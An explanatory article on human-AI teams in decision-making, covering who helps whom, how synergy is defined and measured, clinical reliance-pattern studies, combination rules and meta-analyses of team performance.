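# Who complements whom in human-AI teams: people helping AI, AI helping people, and each helping the other

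## What does it mean to ask who complements whom?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that work on a common task and depend on each other's contributions. People build such teams because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. A person overlooks things and weighs evidence inconsistently, while a trained model processes large amounts of data consistently but can make serious errors on cases unlike its training data. Even the weaker member may therefore be able to make up for some of the stronger one's mistakes. The *complementing flow* of a team is the direction of this help, which can go from the person to the AI, from the AI to the person, or both ways.

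### Three ways to read a scan

When an AI reads every chest X-ray in a hospital and passes the hard ones to a doctor, the doctor complements the AI. Researchers call this handover *deferral*, and it usually depends on a separate model, called a router, that predicts who is more likely to be right on each case. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained routers on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI suggestions. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI suggestions 92.3%. A router that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the AI alone. When the researchers added the option of a radiologist who also sees the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The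 set of images is small, and the researchers had to pool several doctors' readings into one composite "radiologist".

In the reverse arrangement, the doctor reads every scan and the AI advises, so the AI complements the doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes such a system, in which an AI flags possible blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The radiologist can override the AI by dismissing a flag or by diagnosing a clot that it did not flag.

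A doctor and an AI can also question each other's readings. The doctor marks a shadow on the lung, the AI points to a second one that the doctor missed, and the doctor rejects a label that the AI got wrong. This is *peer-to-peer* or *bidirectional* complementing. Real imaging systems tend to be only partly bidirectional. The one in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) assists clinicians through the phases of reading an image and lets them supervise and correct errors at each stage. A second reader can catch missed findings, which make up 42% of errors in clinical imaging according to an estimate the paper cites. Some are missed because the first reader stopped after finding one thing.

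Help can go in both directions within a single system. When Sun and colleagues' best router sends an X-ray to a radiologist, the radiologist is helping the AI. If the AI's suggestion comes with the X-ray, the AI is also helping the radiologist. So the direction may apply to one case, or one step in a case, rather than to the whole system.

### Where the idea comes from

The question grew out of research on *hybrid intelligence*, the combination of human and machine abilities. *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (Kamar, 2016) dealt mainly with people making up for the shortcomings of AI. One of its examples is CrowdSynth, a system for classifying images of galaxies from Galaxy Zoo, a project that relies on volunteers to label them. CrowdSynth combined automated image analysis with the volunteers' answers, and before asking for another answer it estimated whether that answer would be worth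 its cost. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with 47% of the workers. Human help has a cost, varies in quality and is not always available, so the AI needs a way to decide when to ask for it. Kamar ended by arguing that the role of helper is too limiting for critical applications, where people should be partners and machines should be able to support their teammates in turn.

Three years later, *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) described both one-way directions. In "AI in the loop of human intelligence", a system offers predictions and a person decides, as when a physician uses an AI's analysis of CT scans. In "human intelligence in the loop of AI", people label data and tune and debug models. The paper reserved the term hybrid intelligence for cases where people and AI together achieve what neither could alone and keep learning from each other.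 Its example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned from human experts' moves and later changed how professionals play. Much of what Kamar called hybrid intelligence would not meet this definition. Recent usage is looser again. *Hybrid Intelligence in Action* (Ciftci, Stahmann and Janiesch, 2025) describes a partnership that *can* outperform either side.

In *Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021) named the complementing flow and made it the first dimension of their survey of human-AI teams. Their other dimensions include whether the task is a single prediction or a sequence of decisions, which member has more knowledge and capability, and whose performance the team is meant to improve. They organised the survey around the flow because each direction brings its own problems. They also classified the works by both flow and who knows best, and the table below gives the number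 of works in each combination. Two works appear twice, one in both of the filled bidirectional cells and the other in the last column as both "human complements AI" and bidirectional.

| Direction | Person knows best | AI knows best | Equal or not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human complements AI | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| AI complements human | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Bidirectional | 0 | 11 | 3 |

When help runs one way, it nearly always comes from the member who knows more. The zero in the top row is for a person helping an AI that is better at the task, such as a doctor overseeing a very accurate diagnostic system. The doctor can still be useful if they are right on some of the scans that the AI gets wrong. The table covers what researchers had studied by 2021, so the zero is not evidence that this arrangement fails.

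### Answering when asked, or keeping watch

*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then applied the psychology of teamwork to how people and AI complement each other. Its framework is built around *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Each member, human or AI, has a mental model of the situation that guides its actions. Those actions sample or change the world, and the results update the model, forming a loop. The team as a whole has the same kind of loop, made up of "teaming understanding" (what the members jointly grasp about the team, the task and their communication), "teaming control" (what they jointly do) and the world they share. The members' exchanges link their own loops to the team's.

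The complementing flow is the top level of teaming control and determines how the members relate and who controls the task. *Function allocation*, the level below, divides particular tasks between people and machines, and it can change modes as the work goes on.

Gao and colleagues took the three directions in ATSA from Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey, but they use "human complements AI" differently. In the survey, it covers people who solve cases for the AI, find and repair its failures, or teach it how to act in an unfamiliar environment. In ATSA, the person usually monitors the AI and steps in to prevent mistakes. Kamar's paper includes both roles, with a volunteer who labels galaxies and a driver who must keep an eye on a semi-autonomous car.

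Handling deferred scans and monitoring the AI make very different demands on attention. A doctor who receives deferred scans can do other work until one arrives, while a doctor who monitors has to look at scans the AI has apparently dealt with and notice the one that is wrong. Zahedi and Kambhampati treat constant watching as a defect of some teaching methods, and point to a remedy in which the AI learner asks for advice when it needs it. Doing well at handling deferred scans is weak evidence of doing well at monitoring.

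In ATSA, each direction also requires a kind of understanding. When the AI complements a person, the person has to understand the AI well enough to judge when to trust it. This is *AI interpretability*, which the survey had already stressed. When a person complements the AI, Gao and colleagues consider *human interpretability* vital, meaning that the AI can tell the person's state from behaviour or bodily signals. For example, a car that may need its driver to take over should be able to detect that the driver is watching a film. Peers have to communicate and give feedback in both directions.

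For this direction, Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey called for an AI that can reason about when and how to use human input, rather than for human interpretability. The difference follows from the two views of the helper. For a router that defers X-rays to a doctor, a record of the doctor's past accuracy is more useful than a measure of the doctor's alertness. Gao and colleagues arrived at their pairing by reviewing and combining theories. They say that ATSA still needs empirical validation, and that researchers must first find practical ways to measure a team's awareness while it works.

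### Doing, helping and deciding

Who does the task, who helps, and who has the final say are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Zahedi and Kambhampati distinguish one-way arrangements, in which one member is responsible for the task and the other advises or observes, from bidirectional ones, in which both are responsible. These categories don't determine whose answer is final.

The hospital whose AI passes hard X-rays to a doctor could either let the AI's own reports go out unsigned or require a doctor to sign every one. The AI does most of the reading under either policy and the doctor supplies what it lacks, but only under the signature rule does the doctor also make the final decision on the easy scans. Similarly, the radiologist advised by an AI usually makes the decision, but a hospital could forbid anyone to dismiss the AI's flag without a second opinion, and the AI would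 still be the helper.

Gao and colleagues insist on this separation. They argue that a person can complement an AI and still keep ultimate authority over the decision. The AI may control the task for a while, as a self-driving system does, as long as it gives way when the person takes over. But they also say that a human-AI system should be able to prevent excessive control by a person, such as a suicidal pilot or a drunk driver. It is hard to see how the person's authority could be ultimate in those cases.

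Teams also differ in how they reach a final answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes deferral, where only one member's judgment becomes the team's answer, from joint judgment, where both assess the case and a person or a rule combines their assessments. Under pure deferral, no person assesses the scans that the AI decides itself, so any disagreement about them goes unseen.

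### Better than whom?

Whether a team works well depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a doctor alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, an AI alone reads 88, and the two together read 85. The team has achieved *augmentation*, because it does better than the doctor alone. It has not achieved *synergy*, which requires beating the AI alone as well, with at least 89 correct. The hospital may have good reasons to keep the doctor involved, but on these figures doing so leads to three more errors per 100 scans than using the AI alone.

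Campagner and colleagues put the same idea formally. Let X be the truth about a case, H the person's judgment, A the AI's and F the final decision. Synergy then requires two inequalities to hold together:

- Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), which they call human augmentation;
- Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X), which they call AI augmentation.

Judging help in only one direction can make a team look better than it is. If the AI is there to help the doctor, it seems natural to ask whether the doctor improved, and the team with 85 correct readings passes that test. If the doctor is there to help the AI, it seems natural to ask whether the AI's results improved. Suppose a weaker AI gets 70 readings right, the same doctor 80, and the two together 76. The team passes this test because the doctor corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but the doctor would have done better alone. Synergy (many papers say *complementarity*)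 avoids both problems because it requires the team to beat whichever member is better. In the study by Sun and colleagues, radiologists with AI suggestions did so by three readings in a thousand.

Most experiments cannot test whether a human-AI team outperforms both of its members. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, includes 1,955 comparisons between human-AI combinations and people working alone. Only 171 of these could also be compared with the AI working alone. On average, the combinations beat people alone but fell short of the better member. Campagner and colleagues attribute performance above that level to either member's ability to identify and correct the other's errors.

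### Five kinds of team under one name

Results about "human-AI teams" also come from very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers containing 54 experimental studies and sorted the teams by how members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how they communicate. Five types accounted for 42 of the studies:

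- **AI assistant** (18 studies): the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides, for instance on how to label an image.
- **Ad hoc dependency** (11): three or more members with different roles work closely together, such as an AI navigator with a human pilot and a human photographer.
- **Ad hoc forced dependency** (6): one person and one AI go back and forth because neither can easily finish alone, as in a cooking game where each controls different steps.
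- **Paired equanimity** (4): one person and one AI share the same role and the lead, for example as two players trying to score in the video game *Rocket League*.
- **Group equanimity** (3): three or more members share the same role, such as a group that answers quiz questions with an AI.

A finding about how two *Rocket League* players share the lead does not apply to an image-labelling study where the person always decides. Team size is not enough to tell the types apart, because three of the five consist of one person and one AI. Hughes and Habli base their argument on these differences in structure; they did not test whether a result from one type fails in another. A single author did the coding, and the search included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it probably missed much of the work on deferral.

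An AI acted as adviser in 32 of the studies they counted and a person did in four studies, while people managed others in 20 studies and AIs did in two. Much of the experimental work on human-AI teams is therefore about an AI helping a person who stays in charge, and it offers little guidance on how well a person can help an AI that is failing.

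## When can a human and an AI together beat the better of the two?

A team can beat its better member only if the other member is right on some of the cases that the better one gets wrong, or if the two can work out an answer that neither had alone. Suppose a doctor and an AI each read 80 of 100 scans correctly. If they misread the same 20, neither can correct the other. If they never misread the same scan, at least one of them is right every time, and a team that always knew whom to believe would make no mistakes. An AI that misreads only five scans is more accurate, but a doctor who misreads the same five can't correct any of its errors.

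### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why humans and AI make different errors. One is *information asymmetry*, where they have different information. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, while an AI has only the scan. The other is *capability asymmetry*, where they process the same information differently. People can learn a task from a few examples and draw on what they know about the world, while a model needs a lot of training data but can pick up very small variations in it. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, complain that researchers rarely state which difference they expect a team to benefit from.

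Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate experiment. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. The AI had each house's address, size and number of rooms but no photograph. When people had no photograph either, the team's average error was $160,095, hardly better than the AI's $163,080. When people could see a photograph, the team's error fell to $148,009. People with photographs were still much worse than the AI when they worked alone, with an average error of $200,510, but the photographs gave them information the AI lacked.

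In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with the help of one of two AIs. The researchers had trained one of the AIs to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI alone misclassified four of the 15 images (26.7%), and people alone misclassified about 30%. Teams with the ordinary AI misclassified 24.7%, and teams with the specially trained AI misclassified 14.6%.

The researchers picked the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them and make different errors. On the full set of test images, the specially trained AI was less accurate, with 33.8% wrong against the other's 26.7%. The experiment is good evidence that people can exploit different errors when there are plenty of them, but it doesn't show how often such differences arise in practice.

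### How much room a team has

Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much a team could gain. The *complementarity potential* is the average error of the better member, since a perfect team would remove all of it. If L_H, L_A and L_F are the average errors of the person, the AI and the final decision, then:

- complementarity potential = min(L_H, L_A);
- complementarity effect = min(L_H, L_A) − L_F, the part of the potential that the team realizes.

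The potential has two parts. The *inherent* part is the error that the team could avoid by taking the other member's answer. The *collaborative* part is the error that would remain even if the team always picked the better answer. The members can remove it only by finding a new answer together.

In the paper's example, a person and an AI each attempt the same 25 tasks. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both fail on five. The potential is the 13 tasks the AI gets wrong. Eight of these are inherent potential, because the person has the right answer, and five are collaborative potential, because neither does. If the team gets nine wrong, the effect is four, because it makes four fewer errors than the AI alone. The team may have used the person's right answer on three tasks and found new right answers on three more, but got two wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

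In the image experiment, the inherent potential with the ordinary AI was 6.4% of answers, and people realized 58% of it. With the specially trained AI, the potential was 24.8%, and people realized 89% of it. However, they lost some of these gains by abandoning right answers.

### Who wins the disagreements

Campagner and colleagues code each case with three digits to show where a team gains and loses. The digits stand for the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a case coded 101, for example, only the AI was wrong. The eight possible codes are called *reliance patterns*. The table explains what each means when a person makes the final decision and gives counts from two medical studies.

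| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone was right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person changed the answer | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | The person rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | The person rightly gave way to the AI | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
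| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person changed to the right answer | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Everyone was wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

Two conditions follow from these patterns. X, H, A and F have the same meanings as in the definition of synergy, but all are now answers to a yes-or-no question. *Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is more likely wrong than right: Pr(A ≠ X | F = H ≠ A) > ½. This happens only in patterns 101 and 010, so the condition is the same as Pr(101) > Pr(010). *Algorithmic correction* means that when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is more likely wrong than right: Pr(H ≠ X | F = A ≠ H) > ½, or Pr(011) > Pr(100).

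To compare the team with the AI alone, take the patterns that end in 1 and subtract those with 1 in the middle. The patterns 011 and 111 appear in both groups and cancel. The same subtraction works for the person:

- Pr(F = X) − Pr(A = X) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] + [Pr(001) − Pr(110)]
- Pr(F = X) − Pr(H = X) = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] + [Pr(001) − Pr(110)]

Campagner and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that a team reaches synergy exactly when the net gain from correcting each member outweighs the net loss from changing answers on which both members agreed.

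Many teams never change an answer on which the human and the AI agree. The patterns 001 and 110 then don't occur, so the second bracket in each line is zero. This gives Theorem 1: a team that never changes these shared answers reaches synergy exactly when it has both human correction and algorithmic correction.

If the AI is more accurate than the person and the team respects agreement, a team that beats the AI also beats the person. Human correction is therefore necessary and sufficient for synergy (Proposition 2). If the person is more accurate, the same holds for algorithmic correction (Proposition 3). So when a doctor helps a more accurate AI, the team performs as well as the AI alone if half of the doctor's overrides are right, provided that all errors are equally serious.

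### Two clinical cases

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips with a real AI. In both, the doctors answered first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision.

The radiologists alone were right in 76% of the readings, the AI in 80% and the team in 77%. Algorithmic correction held, because the radiologists rightly gave way to the AI 46 times and wrongly 21 times. Human correction failed, because they rightly overruled it 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Where they and the AI had agreed, they also changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and one wrong answer to a right one. The team therefore got 46 fewer of the 1,548 readings right than the AI alone, since (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46. With the AI's help, the radiologists got 15 more readings right than they had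 alone, but they would have gained more by accepting all its answers.

In the colorectal study, the endoscopists scored 0.77, the AI 0.73 and the team 0.80. Both kinds of correction held, with 954 against 251 for human correction and 827 against 540 for algorithmic correction. The team beat the endoscopists, its better member, by (827 − 540) + (245 − 173) = 359 of 10,580 readings. Most of that gain, 287 readings, came from the AI, even though it was less accurate than the endoscopists.

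When a human and an AI make different errors, they can do better together than either would alone, but someone has to recognize which answer is right. The knee team had more room to improve than the colorectal team. At least one member was right in 94.6% of the knee team's readings, compared with 87.0% in the colorectal study. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have put the knee team 14.4 percentage points above the AI, but it finished 3.0 points below. Doing the same would have put the colorectal team 10.2 points above the endoscopists, but it finished only 3.4 points above.

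### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues analysed five more studies in the same way. Doctors looked for abnormal heartbeats on ECGs, spinal fractures on X-rays, and signs of bleeding risk, small-bowel inflammation and ulcerative colitis in endoscopic images. Three of the seven teams reached synergy. The last two columns of the table below come from the published pattern counts. Human correction holds when the final column is above 50%.

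| Study | Person | AI | Team | Disagreements in which the person's answer stood | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 87% | 46% |
| ECG | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 70% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 74% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 56% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 73% | 59% |
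| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 47% | 79% |

The AI was the better member in all four studies that missed synergy, and the person was the better member in all three that achieved it. Algorithmic correction held in every study, while human correction failed in only those four. Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap*. They suggest that when an AI is clearly stronger, people rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

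The counts suggest that the doctors trusted the AI too little when it was right, rather than relying on it too much. The radiologists wrongly overruled the AI 238 times, but gave up a right answer for its wrong one (*automation bias*) only 21 times. In the four failed studies, doctors stuck to their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, compared with 47% to 73% in the successful ones.

A simpler explanation is that a better AI is right in most disagreements, so a person who overrules it at random will usually be wrong. The radiologists were right in 44% of all their disagreements with the AI and in 46% of those where they insisted on their own answer, so they were barely better than chance at choosing when to insist. The endoscopists were right in 58% of disagreements and in 79% of those where they insisted. The stronger the AI is, the more selective a person needs to be about overruling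 it to improve on its answers.

The ulcerative colitis study shows that a team can reach synergy even if people use the AI's advice badly. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. But they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 141 times, so the advice still corrected more mistakes than it caused. Since the doctors were already better than the AI, that improvement was enough for the team to beat both.

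These studies illustrate the theory but are not a controlled test of it. The theorems are arithmetic, so they hold for any set of counts. The two corrections are calculated from the same final decisions as the team's accuracy, so they can explain a result but not predict it. To find out whether strong AIs make people worse at correcting errors, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and the doctors the same.

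Five of the seven AIs were simulated, and simulated AIs may not make the same errors as real ones. The doctors always committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them stick to it. Teams in which the AI answers first, or passes only some cases to a person, could behave differently. The small-bowel study fell short of showing human correction by 336 cases to 350, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

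### Why no ready-made rule guarantees synergy

If people are bad at choosing between two answers, a formula might do it for them. A hospital could, for example, average the doctor's and the AI's probabilities or go with whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such formula is safe, even when both the human and the AI judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

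Peng and colleagues assume that each team member is *calibrated*. If a doctor is calibrated, exactly 90% of the scans to which the doctor gives a 90% chance of disease show disease, and likewise for every other probability. A rule turns the members' probabilities for a case into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worse* member, whatever the cases. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same member every time, except when another member is completely certain.

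The example below follows the construction in their proof. There are 64 scans, and both members are calibrated.

| Scans | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 100% | 95% | Disease |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 65% | No disease |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Disease |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | 95% | Disease |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 65% | No disease |
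| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Disease |

If the doctor and the AI each answer yes when their own estimate is above 50%, each gets 59 scans right. Averaging their estimates gets only 58, because it leads to a yes on all six healthy scans. Following the more confident member gives the same result. Each member's confidence is a reliable guide on its own, but not once the other member's opinion is also known. For example, the doctor's 90% is accurate over all the scans that receive it, but not over the three where the AI gives 40%.

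In the same table, whenever one member gives 90% and the other 40%, the patient is healthy. A hospital with records of past cases would notice this, and a rule that used it would get all 64 scans right. The team needs data that pairs both members' judgments with the truth, which is what researchers use to train the routers that pass hard X-rays to doctors. Methods such as majority voting can also succeed without such data if the voters make their errors independently, but nobody can guarantee that for a doctor and an AI that look at the same scan.

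The exception for certainty is also useful, because a calibrated member who is completely certain is always right. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one member the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. A person could correct an AI this way, or an AI could correct a person. The guarantee requires complete certainty, so being 95% sure is not enough.

The theorem covers rules that see both members' probabilities for every case, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as being about rules that use only each member's overall accuracy. However, it is a worst-case result. Every rule that truly combines judgments does worse than both members on some set of cases, but it may still do well on the scans a particular hospital sees. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. If the answers are probabilities scored by squared error,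 simple averaging never does worse than the worse member.

### Putting the weight in the right place

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out how a team's reliance on each member has to vary. They divide cases into types and assume that on each type the team's error lies between the person's and the AI's. The closer the team's error is to the person's, the more *weight* the team gives the person.

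If the weight is the same for every type, synergy is impossible, because the team's average error is then a weighted average of the members' average errors and cannot be lower than both. Synergy is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

In one of their examples, doctors rate the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. They are off by 0.75 on average, and the AI is off by 0.50. Patient records come in two equally common types, and the team gives the doctor's rating a weight of 25% on the first and 75% on the second.

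| Type of record | Doctor's error | AI's error | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats the AI because it gives more weight to whoever is better on each type, even though it doesn't choose perfectly. The gap between the members also has to be large enough. If the doctor's errors are 1.00 and 0.50 and the AI's are 0.35 and 0.65, their averages don't change, but the same weights give a team error of 0.53, worse than the AI alone.

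Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let w be the weight on the person for a given type, and let δ_H and δ_A be how far each member's error on that type lies above or below its own average. If the AI is better on average, synergy requires

(L_H − L_A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δ_A − δ_H).

The left-hand side is the loss from involving a less accurate person at all. The right-hand side is the covariance between the person's weight and the AI's relative weakness, and it is large when the team relies on the person where the AI does unusually badly. In the table's example, the two sides are 0.125 and 0.175, and the difference of 0.05 equals the team's gain over the AI. The team can still gain when both members do worse on the same type of case, such as blurry images, as long as one of them gets much worse than the other.

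For synergy in this model, the team must do worse than the unaided person on at least one type of case. In the table, the error on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to groups of patients, results improve on average but get worse for one group.

The claim that fixed weights can't beat the better member assumes that the team's error always lies between the members' errors. That is reasonable when a team picks one of two answers, but not when it averages numbers. If a doctor estimates a tumour at 18 mm, an AI estimates 22 mm, and it measures 20 mm, their average is exactly right. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that a fixed weighting of numerical estimates can beat both members when their errors partly cancel. So a simple average may be enough for estimating house prices, but deciding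 whether a scan shows a fracture requires knowing when to trust the human and when to trust the AI.

### Is beating the better member the right standard?

Ferrario also proposes a stricter standard, which requires a team to beat the best available answer on each case rather than the best single member overall. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can at most match the best available answer, so it cannot meet this standard. None of the seven clinical teams met it. To do so, the colorectal team would have had to be right in more than 87.0% of the readings, the share in which at least one member was right.

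The stricter standard is useful for seeing how many right answers a team discards, and Ferrario recommends it where individual errors matter, as in diagnosis. It is less useful for deciding whether to form a team, because a hospital can use the doctor alone or the AI alone but has no ideal judge who always knows which of them is right.

Other critics think that researchers put too much emphasis on synergy itself. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy can be measured only once the truth is known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient. It may also disappear when someone updates the AI. Two very poor performers can reach synergy by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A tiny gain counts as much as a large one, even if it takes hours of extra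 work or worsens results for one group of patients.

Ferrario and colleagues keep synergy as one piece of evidence that a team works reliably. If a team has repeatedly outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, a patient has some reason to accept its next diagnosis. But a team can be reliable without synergy. A doctor who accepted every answer from a perfect AI would form a reliable team with it, even though the team could not outperform the AI. Synergy is also not sufficient for reliability, so they would also want to know whether the team has been tested under the conditions in which it will work, whether its users are trained, and whether anyone monitors its errors across groups of patients. They also argue that researchers should aim for *efficient* complementarity, since a gain that depends on constant monitoring or long deliberation may only shift the burden onto the person.

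## How often do experiments find synergy?

Although the average human-AI team performs worse than its better member alone, synergy is fairly common in published experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compiled 315 comparisons from decision tasks scored for accuracy. The team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of them, or 44%.

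Their paper is a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies. Meta-analyses usually report the average size of an effect, because simply counting gains would treat tiny and large ones alike. Studies measure performance in different units, such as correct answers or minutes, and *Hedges' g* puts the results on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples.

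Suppose doctors alone read 70 of 100 scans correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 scans. If doctors with an AI average 75, g is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 2 scans, the same g would mean one extra correct scan. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse.

### A review run by AI agents

The same three researchers left nearly all the work on AutoAnalysis to AI agents. To qualify, a paper had to be a peer-reviewed experiment in English in which people worked with generative AI. The search started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows citations in both directions from every paper that qualifies, and it repeats the search in each cycle. By 26 October 2026 it had found 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened their titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.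 GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing a team with people alone on one measure.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked 30 at each stage. Claude agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Neither check measures how many suitable papers the search missed.

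The table compares the results with those from 2024. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Team against person alone (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
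| Effect sizes that include the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Team against better member (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is real replication. The intervals in the bottom row overlap widely, so the lower recent figure is weak evidence that teams have got worse. But the newer studies do count against the earlier hope that synergy would keep rising, as it had in the 2024 data, where the average went from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction.

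### The average depends on who is stronger

In the 2024 data, teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons. Weighting the two figures by the number of comparisons gives about −0.21, close to the published average. If the person had been stronger in 249 comparisons and the AI in the other 121, the same calculation would give about +0.13. So the negative average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose.

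Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time on both, but people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews and better at identifying birds.

| Task | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the stronger member is also right in most disagreements, as with the clinical teams.

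AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird teams reached synergy. AutoAnalysis also found more augmentation where the AI was stronger. An organisation that measures only how much its staff improve could therefore rate AI help most highly on tasks where the AI would do better alone.

### Dividing the work

AutoAnalysis found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also found more augmentation when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

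These findings are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some will look important by chance. The synergy result for divided work would fail a standard correction for just two tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as easier tasks or more skilled participants, so the association does not show that dividing the work causes better results. The finding on explanations is also new, since explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy in the 2024 analysis.

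The 2024 analysis contains only three experiments with a fixed division of labour. In one, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then produced the assessment. Accuracy reached 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified images and passed on those it predicted a person would classify better. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone. The average synergy across the three experiments was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

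The timing of the AI's output may matter too. A reanalysis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Even so, their teams rarely reached full complementarity.

### Neither analysis codes the direction of help

In all three of those experiments, the person was making up for the AI's weaknesses. But neither meta-analysis separately reports who was helping whom, so neither average can show whether a person helping an AI does better than an AI helping a person. The 2024 meta-analysis codes for the type of task, data, AI and participant, whether the AI gave explanations or its confidence, whether the person or the AI did better alone, and whether the two divided the work. The features in AutoAnalysis are similar.

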